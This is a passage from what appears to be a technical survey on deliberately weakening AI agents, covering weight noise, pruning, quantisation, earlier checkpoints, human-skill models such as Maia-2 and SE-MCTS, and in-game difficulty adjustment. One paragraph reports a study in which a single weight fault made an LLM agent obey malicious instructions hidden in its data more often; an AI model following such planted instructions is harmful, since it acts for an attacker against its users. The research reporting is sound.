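The particular thresholds probably don't apply to trained networks. About 97% of the weights in the ordinary networks are exactly zero, and adding noise to them creates small stray signals. When Lehmann added noise only to the other weights, success at 10⁻⁷ was 45% instead of 31%. Even running the networks in a slightly coarser number format changed the decisions of 11 out of 60. The curves also rest on only one or two noise draws per network.

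### Random changes to language models

A very small random change to a language model may have no measurable effect. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, tested this on a model with 0.8 billion weights that already carried a published patch. GPT-6 Astra designed a further edit to 0.011% of the weights, meant to improve the model's spatial reasoning, and the researchers compared it with a random change matched to it:

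| Version | Directions from an observer's viewpoint (of 128) | Chains of directions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 34 | 69 |
| Deliberate edit | 31 | 65 |
| Random change | 26 | 67 |

The 128-question test could hardly have revealed any damage, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 32 on it. The other test could have revealed damage, since such a model scores only 38 out of 200 on it, but after the random change the model answered only two fewer questions correctly.

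The effect of the published patch depends heavily on which weights receive which changes. The patch alters 0.016% of the weights and raised the average score on the 200-question test from 38 to 67. When Yang and colleagues shuffled its changes among the weights of each array it edits, keeping the size of the change the same, the scores were 39 and 40.

Larger noise can improve a model at some tasks, so someone who adds noise to weaken a model at programming may get a copy that programs better. Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes across seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. In larger models, a higher share of random changes improved performance, although part of the gain came from better formatting of the answers. How often random changes help also depends on the behaviour. *On Potentiality and Actuality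 Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes at several noise sizes and found no improvement in three of the behaviours it tested.

Damage to a single weight, however, can lower an agent's accuracy. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left the fault in place while the agent worked. They ran 218 tasks repeatedly, with and without faults, for 6,814 runs in total. On a smart-home benchmark, the accuracy of the model Qwen3.6-27B fell from 75.6% to 71.4%.

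The average drop was modest, but outcomes differed greatly between runs. In some runs the model repeated one word fragment until it hit its output limit. On a benchmark with several rounds of tool use, this happened in 11.3% of the damaged runs, and no agent recovered from it. Agents based on the same model did recover from about a quarter of their malformed tool calls, because they could read the error and try again.

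Rubey and colleagues ran the full benchmark on a model with one particular fault, chosen because it had once led the agent to obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. With this fault, such attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, while the share of useful tasks completed went from 56% to 58%. A test that measured only task success would have missed the damage. This kind of damage is rare, since the attack rate hardly changed when averaged over all the random faults.

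### Pruning and quantising agents that act

Engineers prune and quantise networks to save memory and computing time, so they try to make the least harmful changes. Their results still show that the amount of damage is a poor predictor of the loss of strength.

Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Run with Scissors*, removed two of every four weights from models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Under both rules they tried for choosing the weights, one model's success rate at handling objects in simulation fell from 85.2% to zero, and another's success rate at navigation fell from 43% to zero. In an earlier study they cite, removing the same share of weights from a language model lowered its average accuracy by only 2.94% under the better rule. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) collects results in which some control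 networks lost more than 95% of their weights without performing worse.

Pruning made the robots more dangerous as well as less capable. The share of episodes with a safety violation, such as a collision, rose from 33.4% to 46.4% or 51.6% in the first model, depending on the pruning rule, and from 23% to 46% or 100% in the second.

Results depend heavily on which part of the network is pruned. When Jabbour and colleagues pruned only the language-processing part of the navigation model, the model kept a success rate of 23%. *PruneCheck* (2026) describes a method that tests each cut on the robot's actual task before accepting it. In one case, the accepted cut removed 82.2% of the calculations in the part that produces movements, and success over 500 episodes fell only from 93.0% to 91.8%.

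Quantising to four bits often makes little difference to language-model agents. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), the four-bit versions of three models scored from 1.3 points lower to 8.0 points higher than the 16-bit versions, and none of the differences was statistically clear. Dong and colleagues found losses of 1–3% in tool use and workflow planning but 10–15% in more realistic applications, including text games and simulated science experiments. The models also lost more accuracy when they had to answer in a structured data format than in plain text.

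Quantising a model below four bits can harm its performance on long tasks well before short ones. *NariQ* (2026) cites a three-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B that scored 96.9% on competition mathematics, versus 97.7% for the original, but completed only 63% as many long programming tasks. Versions quantised by a different method, to three bits or an average of 2.5, matched the original in every test. The number of bits therefore can't serve as a strength setting by itself.

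Damage can go undetected when an agent's benchmark score barely changes. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested quantised agents on simulated customer-service tasks, with 456 episodes for each version. In telecom tasks, the four-bit version of Gemma-4-31B scored 65.4%, versus 66.7% for the original, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The score barely moved because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per episode. Counting only episodes with at most two failed calls widened the gap from 1.3 points to 16.7.

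Nearly all of these errors were ones that the original model already made, only less often. The Qwen-3.6 models, which rarely made them, showed no significant change. This suggests a useful check before damaging an agent: look at its occasional mistakes at full strength, since the damage may multiply those first. (Deliberately removing dangerous knowledge from a language model is a separate technique, covered in the section on language-model agents.)

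### Playing an earlier checkpoint instead

A checkpoint, a copy of the network saved earlier in training, is also weaker but isn't damaged. Its weights developed together, so its policy and value still fit each other. A damaged network may keep an advanced skill while losing a basic one that supports it.

An early checkpoint may not play like a human beginner. Networks that learn from self-play acquire skills in a different order from humans, as ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders in Go shows. But a checkpoint is a stable opponent, because everyone who loads the file gets the same network. One set of rating games is enough to measure its strength at a given search budget.

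Checkpoints also make a better cap than dropout, because a user who can switch off dropout gets the full-strength agent back, while one who receives only an early checkpoint doesn't have the stronger weights. A permanently damaged copy is harder to restore without the original. Jabbour and colleagues brought their pruned navigation model back to 44% success without retraining, but they calculated the correction by comparing the pruned weights with the original ones. Retraining can also restore lost performance. In *SPAR* (2026), a pruned and retrained robot model succeeded in 76 of 120 trials on real hardware, versus 85 for the unpruned model.

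If suitable checkpoints exist, using them is usually better than damaging the network. Damaging it is mainly useful to people who have only the finished network, or who want to study how an agent fails.

### How many random draws to test

Adding fixed noise to a network or removing randomly chosen parts of it produces a different player with each random draw, so a rating describes only the copy that played the games. Dropout that changes at every evaluation needs no special allowance for a lucky or unlucky draw, because every game already includes many draws.

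Suppose that copies made with the same noise setting differ in strength with a standard deviation of 100 Elo points (an invented figure). Playing 1,000 even games with one copy measures that copy to within ±22 points. But a second copy would differ from it by more than 100 points about half the time. It is better to spread the same games over 20 copies, with 50 games each. The standard error of a single copy's rating is then 49 points, and the standard error of the average is

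√(100² + 49²) / √20 ≈ 25

This puts the average strength at that setting within about ±49 points and also shows how much the copies vary. In general, estimating the average to within ±E points at 95% confidence takes about

k = (1.96 · s / E)²

draws, where s is the standard deviation of the measured ratings. Five draws are enough for a first rough idea of s, and about 20 are a sensible minimum for publishing a setting that other people will apply with their own draws. Even then, an individual copy can be far from the average.

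To make a single training partner, it is easier to create five or ten copies, rate each one briefly and save the one closest to the target strength. That copy then needs a fresh set of games to confirm its rating. Other people need its saved weights, rather than the noise setting, to reproduce it.

A cap requires testing more copies, because even the strongest copy must stay below the limit. If 20 random copies all stay below it, up to 14% of future copies could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. Bringing that share below 5% requires 59 copies that all pass, even if the tester measures each copy's strength perfectly.

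## Conditioning the agent on a human skill level

Shortening an agent's search, adding noise to its move choices or damaging its network can lower its rating to a club player's, but these controls don't make it play like a club player. An agent and a person can score equally well against the same opponents while choosing different moves and making different mistakes. A learner who wants an opponent with human weaknesses needs a model trained on human games.

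### Equal ratings, different moves

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether weakening a chess program makes it play more like weaker people. They took Lichess games from nine rating bands between 1100 and 1900, with roughly 500,000 positions per band, and measured agreement with human moves, the share of positions in which a program chose the move the person had played. They left out the first ten plies, which many players know by heart.

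The paper that introduced Maia tested Stockfish limited to depths from 1 to 15 and Lc0 checkpoints from different stages of training. The last three rows of the table are for the Maia models, which learned from human games.

| Program | Highest agreement | Rating band where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
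| Lc0, weakest checkpoint | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Lc0, strongest checkpoint | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100 players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500 players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900 players | 52.9% | 1900 |

Shortening the search did not make Stockfish play like weaker people. Every version, including the shallow ones, matched the moves of the strongest players in the test most often. Even for fairly weak players, the version with the deepest search predicted moves best, although it plays far better chess than they do. The weakest Lc0 checkpoint did agree best with the weakest players, but it matched only about a quarter of their moves, so its weak play differed from theirs.

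Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, compared the positions that arise over whole games. They drew a network for each position, linking each piece to the pieces it attacks or defends and to the empty squares it controls. They measured tension as the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix (a table of which pieces and squares are linked), which tends to rise as the links become denser, and added it up over the first 150 plies. At about the same estimated rating, Stockfish limited to depths 1 to 5 produced more tension than people playing rapid games.

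This is weaker evidence than the move counts. Cerioli and colleagues call their conversion from depth to rating a coarse approximation. They also started the Stockfish games from openings played by top players, while the amateurs chose their own. A person who resigns early also leaves fewer plies to add up. The main problem is that tension doesn't measure mistakes. In another of their tests, a depth-1 Stockfish that played random moves about half the time produced less tension than one that never did, though random moves don't make an engine's play more human.

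### How Maia-2 uses a rating

The original Maia consists of nine networks, each trained on 12 million games from one rating band. They choose moves without search, because even 10 simulations lowered agreement with human moves by several percentage points. Since the networks were trained separately, the 1300 network may find a move that the 1400 network misses.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It sorts each rating into one of 11 categories: below 1100, nine bands of 100 points, and 2000 or above. Choosing a move takes four steps:

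1. The first layers turn the board into a set of features, without using the ratings.
2. The network looks up an embedding, a learned list of numbers, for each player's category.
3. Attention layers combine the features. The network compares each feature's "query" with the "keys" of all the features to decide how much to take from each one.
4. The output layer turns the result into a probability for every move.

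The ratings enter in step 3, where each query q becomes

q′ = q + W · (e₁, e₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the embeddings of the player to move and the opponent, and W is a set of learned weights. Changing a rating therefore changes how the network combines the features from step 1, but not the features themselves.

Maia-2 learns from the moves people played, whereas AlphaZero's policy learns from the moves its own search prefers. Training minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the human's move. If many players rated 1200 reach the same position, and 55% capture a pawn, 30% retreat and 15% blunder a knight, the average loss is lowest when the model gives the three moves exactly those probabilities, so it learns the blunder along with the better moves. Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million Lichess games. They also trained it to predict the result of the game and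 some facts about the position and the move, including which moves are legal.

Maia-2 matched 53.3% of human moves, averaged over three groups of players, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network and 40.4% for Stockfish at depth 15. For players rated up to 1600, cutting Stockfish's search depth from 15 to 3 lowered its match rate only from 36.9% to 36.2%.

Maia-2 also changes more steadily with the rating. In 27% of positions, every step up in rating made the best move more likely, compared with 1% for the separate networks. Changing the player's own rating altered the model's first choice in at most 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%. Even settings far apart therefore agree on most moves, and the difference in strength comes from the rest.

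In a randomised test on Lichess, people asked for a rematch about as often with Maia-2 (41.2%) as with the original Maia (40.3%). In its *Maia-2* code repository, CSSLab now recommends a successor, Maia-3, for new projects.

### Why a setting of 1200 may not play at 1200

A model can predict 1200-rated players well and still play at a different strength. In the invented position above, an agent that always plays the most likely move captures the pawn every time and never blunders the knight, although about one player in seven does. Over a whole game, such an agent avoids many slips that people of that rating make, so it will probably be stronger. An agent that picks each move at random according to the predicted probabilities still makes such slips. An operator has to choose one of these methods and then measure the agent's strength on a ladder, as with any other control.

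The same choice affects agreement. In the example, always playing the most likely move matches 55% of the players. Drawing the move matches

0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 41.5%

even though the model's probabilities are exactly right. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, measured both figures for Maia-2 on blitz games. Its first choice matched the human move 52.3% of the time, and the average probability it gave to the human move, which is the agreement to expect from drawing, was 41.0%. A gap of ten points between two agents may therefore mean only that one of them draws its moves at random.

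Maia-2's lowest skill setting covers every rating below 1100, so a beginner rated 600 and a casual player rated 1050 would get the same opponent.

### Steering a search towards a target rank

SE-MCTS, a method by Chen and colleagues, includes a move's strength score in the PUCT rule. The score comes from a network called the strength estimator, which they trained on 495,000 Go games, 45,000 from each of 11 ranks. The ranks run from 3–5 kyu, the level of a decent amateur, to 9 dan, which on the server they used includes professionals.

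At each training step, the network scores seven randomly chosen moves from every rank and averages them, giving a score βᵢ for rank i, where rank 1 is the strongest. The loss is

L = −Σ log( e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βᵢ₊₁ + … + e^βₙ) )

with the sum running over every rank except the weakest. Each fraction is the Bradley–Terry model extended to several players, and gives the probability that rank i comes out ahead of all the weaker ranks. Minimising the loss pushes the average scores into the right order.

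To estimate an unknown rank, the program averages the scores of all the moves in some games and picks the rank with the nearest average. It was right more than 80% of the time after 15 games and 97.5% after 100. A network trained in the ordinary way to name the rank from a single move was right only 49% of the time after 100 games. When an error of one rank was allowed, the program was right nearly 80% of the time after a single game. However, Chen and colleagues drew the games for each estimate at random from many players of the same rank. Averaging over many players cancels their individual habits, so 15 games by one person may give a less accurate estimate.

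To play at a target rank, SE-MCTS subtracts a penalty from the policy in the PUCT rule:

Q(s,a) + c · (P(s,a) − c₁ · δ(s,a)) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

δ is the distance between the target score and the average score of the moves the search has examined after a, rescaled so that the values in the tree run from 0 to 1. The constant c₁ sets the weight of the penalty. The target score depends on the move number as well as the rank, because strong and weak players open the game in much the same way.

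Take the position from the opening section, in which moves A, B and C had 12, 3 and 1 visits and ordinary PUCT chose B. Suppose c₁ is 0.5 and B is a move that only much stronger players would find:

| Move | Policy P | Difference δ | Ordinary score | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The next simulation now goes to A. For B, the penalty is larger than the policy, so the exploration bonus is negative. Ordinary PUCT raises the score of a neglected move until the search tries it again, but here B's score falls as the other moves are visited, so the search may never return to it.

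An accurate estimator was not enough to control strength. In Chen and colleagues' first version, every setting from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan won between 0% and 6% of its games against a common opponent. The search kept reaching moves that people rarely play, and the estimator had never learned to score them. The solution was to add a twelfth rank, weaker than all the others, made of randomly chosen legal moves. With that addition, the settings came out in the right order. The table shows their scores against the 5-dan setting, along with their agreement with human players of the same rank:

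| Rank | Score against 5-dan setting | Agreement, SE-MCTS | Agreement, move noise | Agreement, full-strength search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 dan | 73.6% | 53.7% | 47.0% | 53.1% |
| 5 dan | – | 50.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% |
| 1 dan | 20.8% | 49.4% | 40.9% | 48.1% |
| 3–5 kyu | 4.0% | 48.2% | 36.6% | 46.9% |

SE-MCTS averaged 51.33% agreement over all 11 ranks, compared with 42.56% for the earlier method, which draws moves at random using the strength index. Chen and colleagues had tuned the index to give about the same strength at each rank. But SE-MCTS doesn't draw its moves at random, so some of the nine-point gap would appear even if both methods modeled human play equally well.

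Comparing SE-MCTS with full-strength search avoids this problem and shows a much smaller gain. Full-strength search matched 50.35% of human moves, about one point less than SE-MCTS. The first version, which couldn't control its strength, matched 52.87%. In chess, SE-MCTS matched 47.25%, against 46.56% for full-strength search. So SE-MCTS's main achievement is to weaken the agent without the loss of human-likeness that random drawing causes.

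The rank names also need checking against human players. Chen and colleagues measured playing strength only in games between programs, so they haven't shown that the 5-dan setting would give a human 5-dan player an even game. The measured gap between settings also depends on the opponents. The 8-dan and 1–2 kyu settings were about 665 Elo points apart when each played the 5-dan setting, but only 423 apart in a round robin of ten programs.

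### Other human-trained models, and the cost

Go players can download a network trained on human games instead of training their own. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes one from July 2024 that predicts the moves of players of different ranks and from different periods, including professionals of a chosen year. Besides making KataGo play more like a human, the network could help a teaching program choose which mistakes to discuss. If two mistakes lose the same number of points, a learner gains less from reviewing one that even somewhat stronger players often make.

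UniMaia takes its skill level from a written prompt. Siu and Istead left a strong Lc0 network unchanged and trained a second branch that reads the prompt and adds corrections to the network's calculations. In blitz games, its first choice matched 55.5% of human moves, compared with 52.3% for Maia-2 and 56.4% for Allie, another model that takes ratings as numbers. Small changes in the prompt's wording can noticeably alter the moves, which makes calibration harder. At ratings far below those in its training games, UniMaia partly reverts to stronger play, probably because the unchanged Lc0 network takes over. An operator who enters a very low rating could therefore get a stronger opponent than intended.

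These methods all need human games and a long training run before they can set an agent's strength. Chen and colleagues' estimator took 242 hours to train on a graphics processor for Go and 69 for chess. According to Siu and Istead, Maia-2 took 13 days on two processors and UniMaia took 31.6 days on two newer ones. Large collections of ranked games exist for chess and Go but not for most other games. However, the estimator still passed 80% accuracy over all 11 Go ranks when trained only on the 9 dan and 3–5 kyu ranks, though it needed 38 games to do so instead of 15. Where human records are missing, Chen and colleagues suggest using AlphaZero checkpoints as the graded players. That could provide a scale of strength, but the agent would learn to imitate checkpoints instead of people.

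### Does a low rating remove knowledge?

When Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting, it may have failed to detect the threat, or it may have detected it and still chosen a bad move. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by holding the position and the network's weights fixed and changing only the rating, using the same rating for both players.

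The researchers searched Lichess games for positions where Maia-2 picks a wrong move at low ratings but the best move from some rating upward. They kept those where the move at the lowest rating was a blunder, meaning it cut the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. This left 1,147,280 positions.

Jiao and colleagues tested which facts about a position the network represents by using probes, which are simple classifiers that each predict one fact from the network's internal numbers. They defined 172 yes-or-no concepts that a program can determine from the board, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces. For each concept and rating, they trained a probe on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and a typical concept's accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage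 points across the ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the network stores these facts in nearly the same form at both ratings.

The next experiment tested whether the internal numbers at low ratings could support better moves. The researchers froze the whole network except the output layer, which holds 8.2% of its weights, and retrained that layer to give the best move at every rating. They trained a separate layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. They also tried feature steering, which leaves the weights alone. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the internal numbers down into features, and the researchers amplified those most closely associated with the concept. The table shows how often each version found the best move in positions kept out of training:

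| Rating | Original | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

At ratings where the original model chose wrong moves, the retrained layers reduced blunders from 52.5% of moves to 8.0%. Steering reduced them to 32.1% and changed probe accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Jiao and colleagues conclude that a low rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses its knowledge and leaves that knowledge in place. They don't claim that this is the only mechanism, or that language models told to act as novices work the same way.

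### How much the retrained layers reveal

The steady probe accuracy is not very surprising, because Maia-2 processes the board before it takes in the ratings. It was also trained to predict the legal moves at every rating, which required keeping track of basic facts about the pieces. Of the 172 concepts, 128 concern only whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. None involves planning several moves ahead.

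Tang and colleagues' own probes of the network predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position more accurately as the rating rose, but predicted whether a player could capture the queen about equally well at every rating. A low setting may therefore preserve the facts about a position but lose some information about which side is better.

The rise from 14.4% to 82.8% is also larger than it would be in ordinary play, because Jiao and colleagues kept only positions that the model gets wrong at the lowest setting and right at the highest. The original 14.4% comes entirely from the 1100–1199 category, since the category below it scores zero by definition. In ordinary positions, changing the player's rating alters the model's first choice at most 22% of the time. The figures therefore don't measure how many Elo points a retrained layer would add over a game.

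The new layers also learned the strong answers directly. For each concept, the researchers kept only positions where the best move acts on that concept and the model at its weakest setting fails to. Suppose the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on the square e5. Many of the correct answers will be captures on e5, so the layer can do well by favouring those captures without detecting whether e5 matters in a given position. The test positions passed the same filter, so this shortcut would work on them too. When Jiao and colleagues tried the layers on positions selected for other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the original model at every rating band except the lowest. The researchers take this as evidence that each layer recovers knowledge of one concept, but the same result would be expected if each layer had only learned to favour certain moves.

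Two results are harder to explain away. When the researchers trained the layers only on the network's internal numbers at the highest rating, accuracy below 1200 still reached 80.0%. Since the training included no low-rating states, those states must closely resemble the high-rating ones in whatever the layers use. Steering, which didn't retrain the model on any answers, still raised accuracy to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. Knowing which concept mattered in each position helped, as did tuning the steering strength to produce more best moves.

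The experiments are good evidence that Maia-2 at a low rating still detects many threats that it fails to act on. They don't show that it has a strong player's full ability available whenever it plays a weak move. Retraining the output layer of an early Maia-2 checkpoint on the same positions could test this larger claim. If that checkpoint, which had learned much less chess, also reached about 80%, most of the improvement would have come from the retraining.

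For a cap, Maia-2's rating input is unsuitable whichever explanation is right, because anyone who can change the setting can simply enter 2000.

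## Adjusting strength during play to suit the opponent

Choosing a fixed setting that suits an opponent requires knowing how strong the opponent is. With dynamic adjustment, the program changes the setting between or during games as it gathers evidence about the opponent. This is a feedback loop in which a signal indicates whether the agent has been too strong or too weak, and a rule turns that signal into a new setting for one of the controls described so far. Most of the difficulty is in finding a good signal. The result of a game is available only once per game and depends partly on luck. The agent's own estimate of the position is available at every move, but it doesn't measure skill.

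### Adjusting after each game

In Wu and colleagues' Go experiments, ELF OpenGo adjusted its strength after each game by changing its strength index z. A lower z makes weaker moves more likely, so the program lowered z after a win and raised it after a loss. It started at z = 0 with a step of 0.375, which Wu and colleagues put at about 100 Elo points. Each later step was 95% as large as the one before, down to a minimum of 0.03, or about 8 points.

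The five opponents were copies of the same program with z fixed at 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. An agent that stayed at z = 0 won between 5.6% and 87.6% of its games, depending on the opponent. When the agent adjusted z over 100 games, in five repetitions per opponent, it won between 43.4% and 54.8%. Its average z came within 0.3 of the opponent's in every case.

The lowest figure, 43.4% against the strongest opponent, is at least partly due to lag. z starts at zero and reaches 2 only after six losses in a row, and those losses count in the average.

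The steps shrink because z would never settle if they stayed large. Even at the right setting, every result pushes z up or down by a full step. Suppose that one unit of z changes the expected score by k when the match is nearly even. The random pushes and the pull back towards the right setting then balance when z is typically off by about

√(Δ / 4k)

where Δ is the size of the step. For ELF OpenGo, one unit of z is worth about 238 Elo points, so k is about 0.34. A constant step of 0.375 would leave z off by about 0.53, or 125 points, while a step of 0.03 leaves it off by about 0.15, or 35 points.

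Small steps also make the agent slow to adapt when its opponent's strength changes. With a step of 0.375, any error halves within two or three games, but with a step of 0.03 this takes about 34 games. Wu and colleagues tested opponents of fixed strength. If a person improved by 100 points after the steps had shrunk, the agent would play too weakly for dozens of games, unless the program returned to larger steps after the agent lost several games in a row.

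Players can also easily manipulate results by losing a few games on purpose to get easy wins later. The rule can't cap the agent's strength, because it raises that strength whenever the agent loses.

### Adjusting during a game

To adjust strength within a single game, Wu and colleagues use W, the search's estimate of the chance of winning after the most visited move. The program lowers z if W is at least 50% and raises it otherwise. It changes z by a full step unless W is between 40% and 60%, where the change is proportional to the distance from 50%, so at 55% it is half a step. The size of a full step decreases linearly from its initial value to zero over 150 moves.

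They played 100 games against each opponent with two initial steps. The table compares the agent's win rates with those of the other methods:

| Opponent's z | Fixed at z = 0 | Adjusted after each game | Adjusted during the game, initial step 0.2 | Adjusted during the game, initial step 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 43.4% | 29% | 15% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 46.6% | 38% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 52.0% | 43% | 49% |
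| −1 | 78.4% | 50.0% | 64% | 73% |
| −2 | 87.6% | 54.8% | 71% | 72% |
| Remaining spread in Elo | 830 | 80 | 311 | 465 |

The last row shows the difference between the scores against the strongest and weakest opponents, after converting both to Elo points. Perfect adjustment would reduce this difference to zero. Adjusting after each game removed about 90% of it, and adjusting during the game removed 63% with the larger step and 44% with the smaller one.

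With the larger step, the average z at the end of 100 games was close to the opponent's, for example 1.85 when the opponent's z was 2. But the final z varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.8, or 330 to 430 Elo points. A single game therefore gives a very poor estimate of an opponent's strength.

Wu and colleagues attribute the uneven win rates to the early moves, which are important and which the program plays before it has seen enough of its opponent. Even at the larger step, z takes at least 11 of the agent's moves to go from 0 to 2, and it doesn't start to change until W has changed. By then a strong opponent may already have a decisive lead.

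The opposite danger is overcorrection, because W reflects the whole game so far. Suppose a weak player loses a group of stones early and the two sides then play equally well. W stays at, say, 80%, so the program keeps lowering z at every move. By the time the lead is gone, z is far below the opponent's level and the agent starts to fall behind. In a simplified model, the lead changes in proportion to the difference in strength, and z changes in proportion to the lead, so both swing back and forth without settling.

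This is why the step has to shrink during the game. Otherwise, Wu and colleagues say, the program makes unreasonable concessions when it is ahead and keeps raising its strength when it is behind. But a smaller step also means the program can hardly adjust its strength late in the game, when it has the most information about its opponent.

### A test on professionals

*Strength Adjustment and Assessment for MCTS-Based Programs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combined both methods and tested them on Go professionals. The program adjusted z during the first three games and only between games for the next 12. The average distance between z and its final value fell by more than half over the first three games, from 1.08 to 0.45. The program's win rates were between 47% and 57%.

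Liu and colleagues report that they could reliably predict the professionals' strength within 15 games. Chen and colleagues say the between-games method generally converges after about 20. Both figures are plausible if "converging" means getting roughly close, because the results of 15 even games determine a rating only to within ±176 Elo points, and those of 20 games only to within ±152. Estimating strength faster requires using the moves, as Chen and colleagues do with a strength estimator trained on human games. Ikeda and Viennot (2013), in *Production of Various Strategies and Position Control for Monte-Carlo Go*, say that a strong human player can roughly judge a weaker one after 20 to 30 moves.

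An even score may not be the best target. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, professionals tended to enjoy opponents slightly stronger than themselves. Children need more wins to stay motivated. Ikeda and Viennot quote a shogi grandmaster who thought it reasonable for a professional playing children after a tournament to win two games and lose 13.

The between-games rule can produce any such rate if its steps up and down differ in size. If z rises by u after a loss and falls by d after a win, it settles where the agent wins a fraction u/(u + d) of its games. For a person to win 60% of games, the agent has to win 40%, so d must be 1.5 times u.

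### AlphaDDA's three rules

Fujita designed AlphaDDA to adapt within a single game, with no information about the opponent except the board positions. It adjusts its strength according to v, the average value its trained AlphaZero network gives the last few positions (one to five, depending on the game and the version). This average ranges from −1 (a certain loss for the agent) to +1 (a certain win). All three versions of AlphaDDA use the same network and weaken the agent as v rises.

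The simulation version changes the amount of search. The number of simulations for the next move is

N = ⌈10^(−A(v + B))⌉

up to a maximum, where the brackets mean rounding up. For Connect4, A is 2.0, B is −1.4 and the maximum is 200. At v = 0.5 the exponent is −2 × (0.5 − 1.4) = 1.8, and 10^1.8 is 63.1, so the agent runs 64 simulations. Fujita's settings for the three games give:

| v | Connect4 | Othello, 6-by-6 board | Othello, full board |
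|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 174 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 35 | 332 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

In Connect4, a fixed agent's rating hardly changes above 40 simulations. The adjusting agent doesn't drop below 40 until v reaches about 0.6, so it plays at practically full strength until it is well ahead. None of the combinations of A and B that Fujita tried could reduce it to one simulation in any of the three games.

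The dropout version switches off part of the network. The dropout probability is

p = A(v + B)

with different values of A and B, and limits of 0 and 0.95. An undamaged copy of the network calculates v first, so the damage doesn't distort the signal. In Connect4, A is 10 and B is −0.2. The network stays intact up to v = 0.2 and reaches maximum damage just below v = 0.3. On the full Othello board, the whole change takes place between 0.9 and 0.95. After tuning, the rule is close to an on/off switch.

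(Anyone copying these formulas should watch the signs. Fujita's printed dropout rule doesn't convert v to the agent's side, which would damage the network of an agent moving second only when it was losing. The results for the two sides are similar, so his program presumably does convert it. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave reprint the simulation rule without its minus sign, which would make the agent search more as it pulled ahead.)

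The third version changes which moves the search prefers, so it can be called the score version. It replaces the PUCT score with

W(s,a) / N(s) + C · √(2 ln(N(s) + 1) / (n(s,a) + 1))

Here W(s,a) is the total value found after move a, n(s,a) is the number of visits to that move, and N(s) and C have the same roles as N(s) and c in PUCT. The program first subtracts a penalty from W(s,a). The penalty is |V(s) + v| on the agent's own moves and |V(s) − v| on the opponent's, where V(s) is the network's value of the position.

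On the opponent's moves, the penalty is smallest if the value stays where it has been, so the search models the opponent as continuing to play at the same level. On the agent's own moves, the penalty is smallest at V(s) = −v, so the rule overcorrects. An agent that has been ahead at 0.8 looks for positions worth −0.8, where it would be just as far behind.

Fujita chose the constants by trying every combination on a grid. Each combination played 40 games against each of the five programs on his ladder, moving first in half of them. He kept the combination with the smallest total difference between wins and losses, counting games as first and second player separately. For the simulation version in Connect4, this meant 180 combinations and 36,000 games. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave object that this tuning takes a lot of computation and requires many matches against the intended opponent or players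 of equal skill. The first objection is right, but the second is only partly right, because a tuned AlphaDDA can face a new opponent without further games. How well the constants suit that opponent still depends on the programs used for tuning.

### How close the games were

Each version played 100 games against eight programs, three of which Fujita had not used for tuning. The table shows the percentage of points each version scored in Connect4, counting a draw as half a point. The last column shows the score that the Elo formula predicts for an agent that is rated 1500 and does not adjust its strength.

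| Opponent | Simulation version | Dropout version | Score version | Fixed agent at 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 50 | 41 | 14 | 6 |
| MCTS, 300 simulations | 23 | 31 | 0 | 21 |
| MCTS, 200 (new) | 34.5 | 43.5 | 1 | – |
| MCTS, 100 | 46 | 56.5 | 1.5 | 49 |
| MCTS, 50 (new) | 58.5 | 79.5 | 3.5 | – |
| Minimax | 69.5 | 73 | 0.5 | 70 |
| Minimax, other scoring rules (new) | 68 | 94 | 4 | – |
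| Random | 98 | 100 | 48.5 | 96 |

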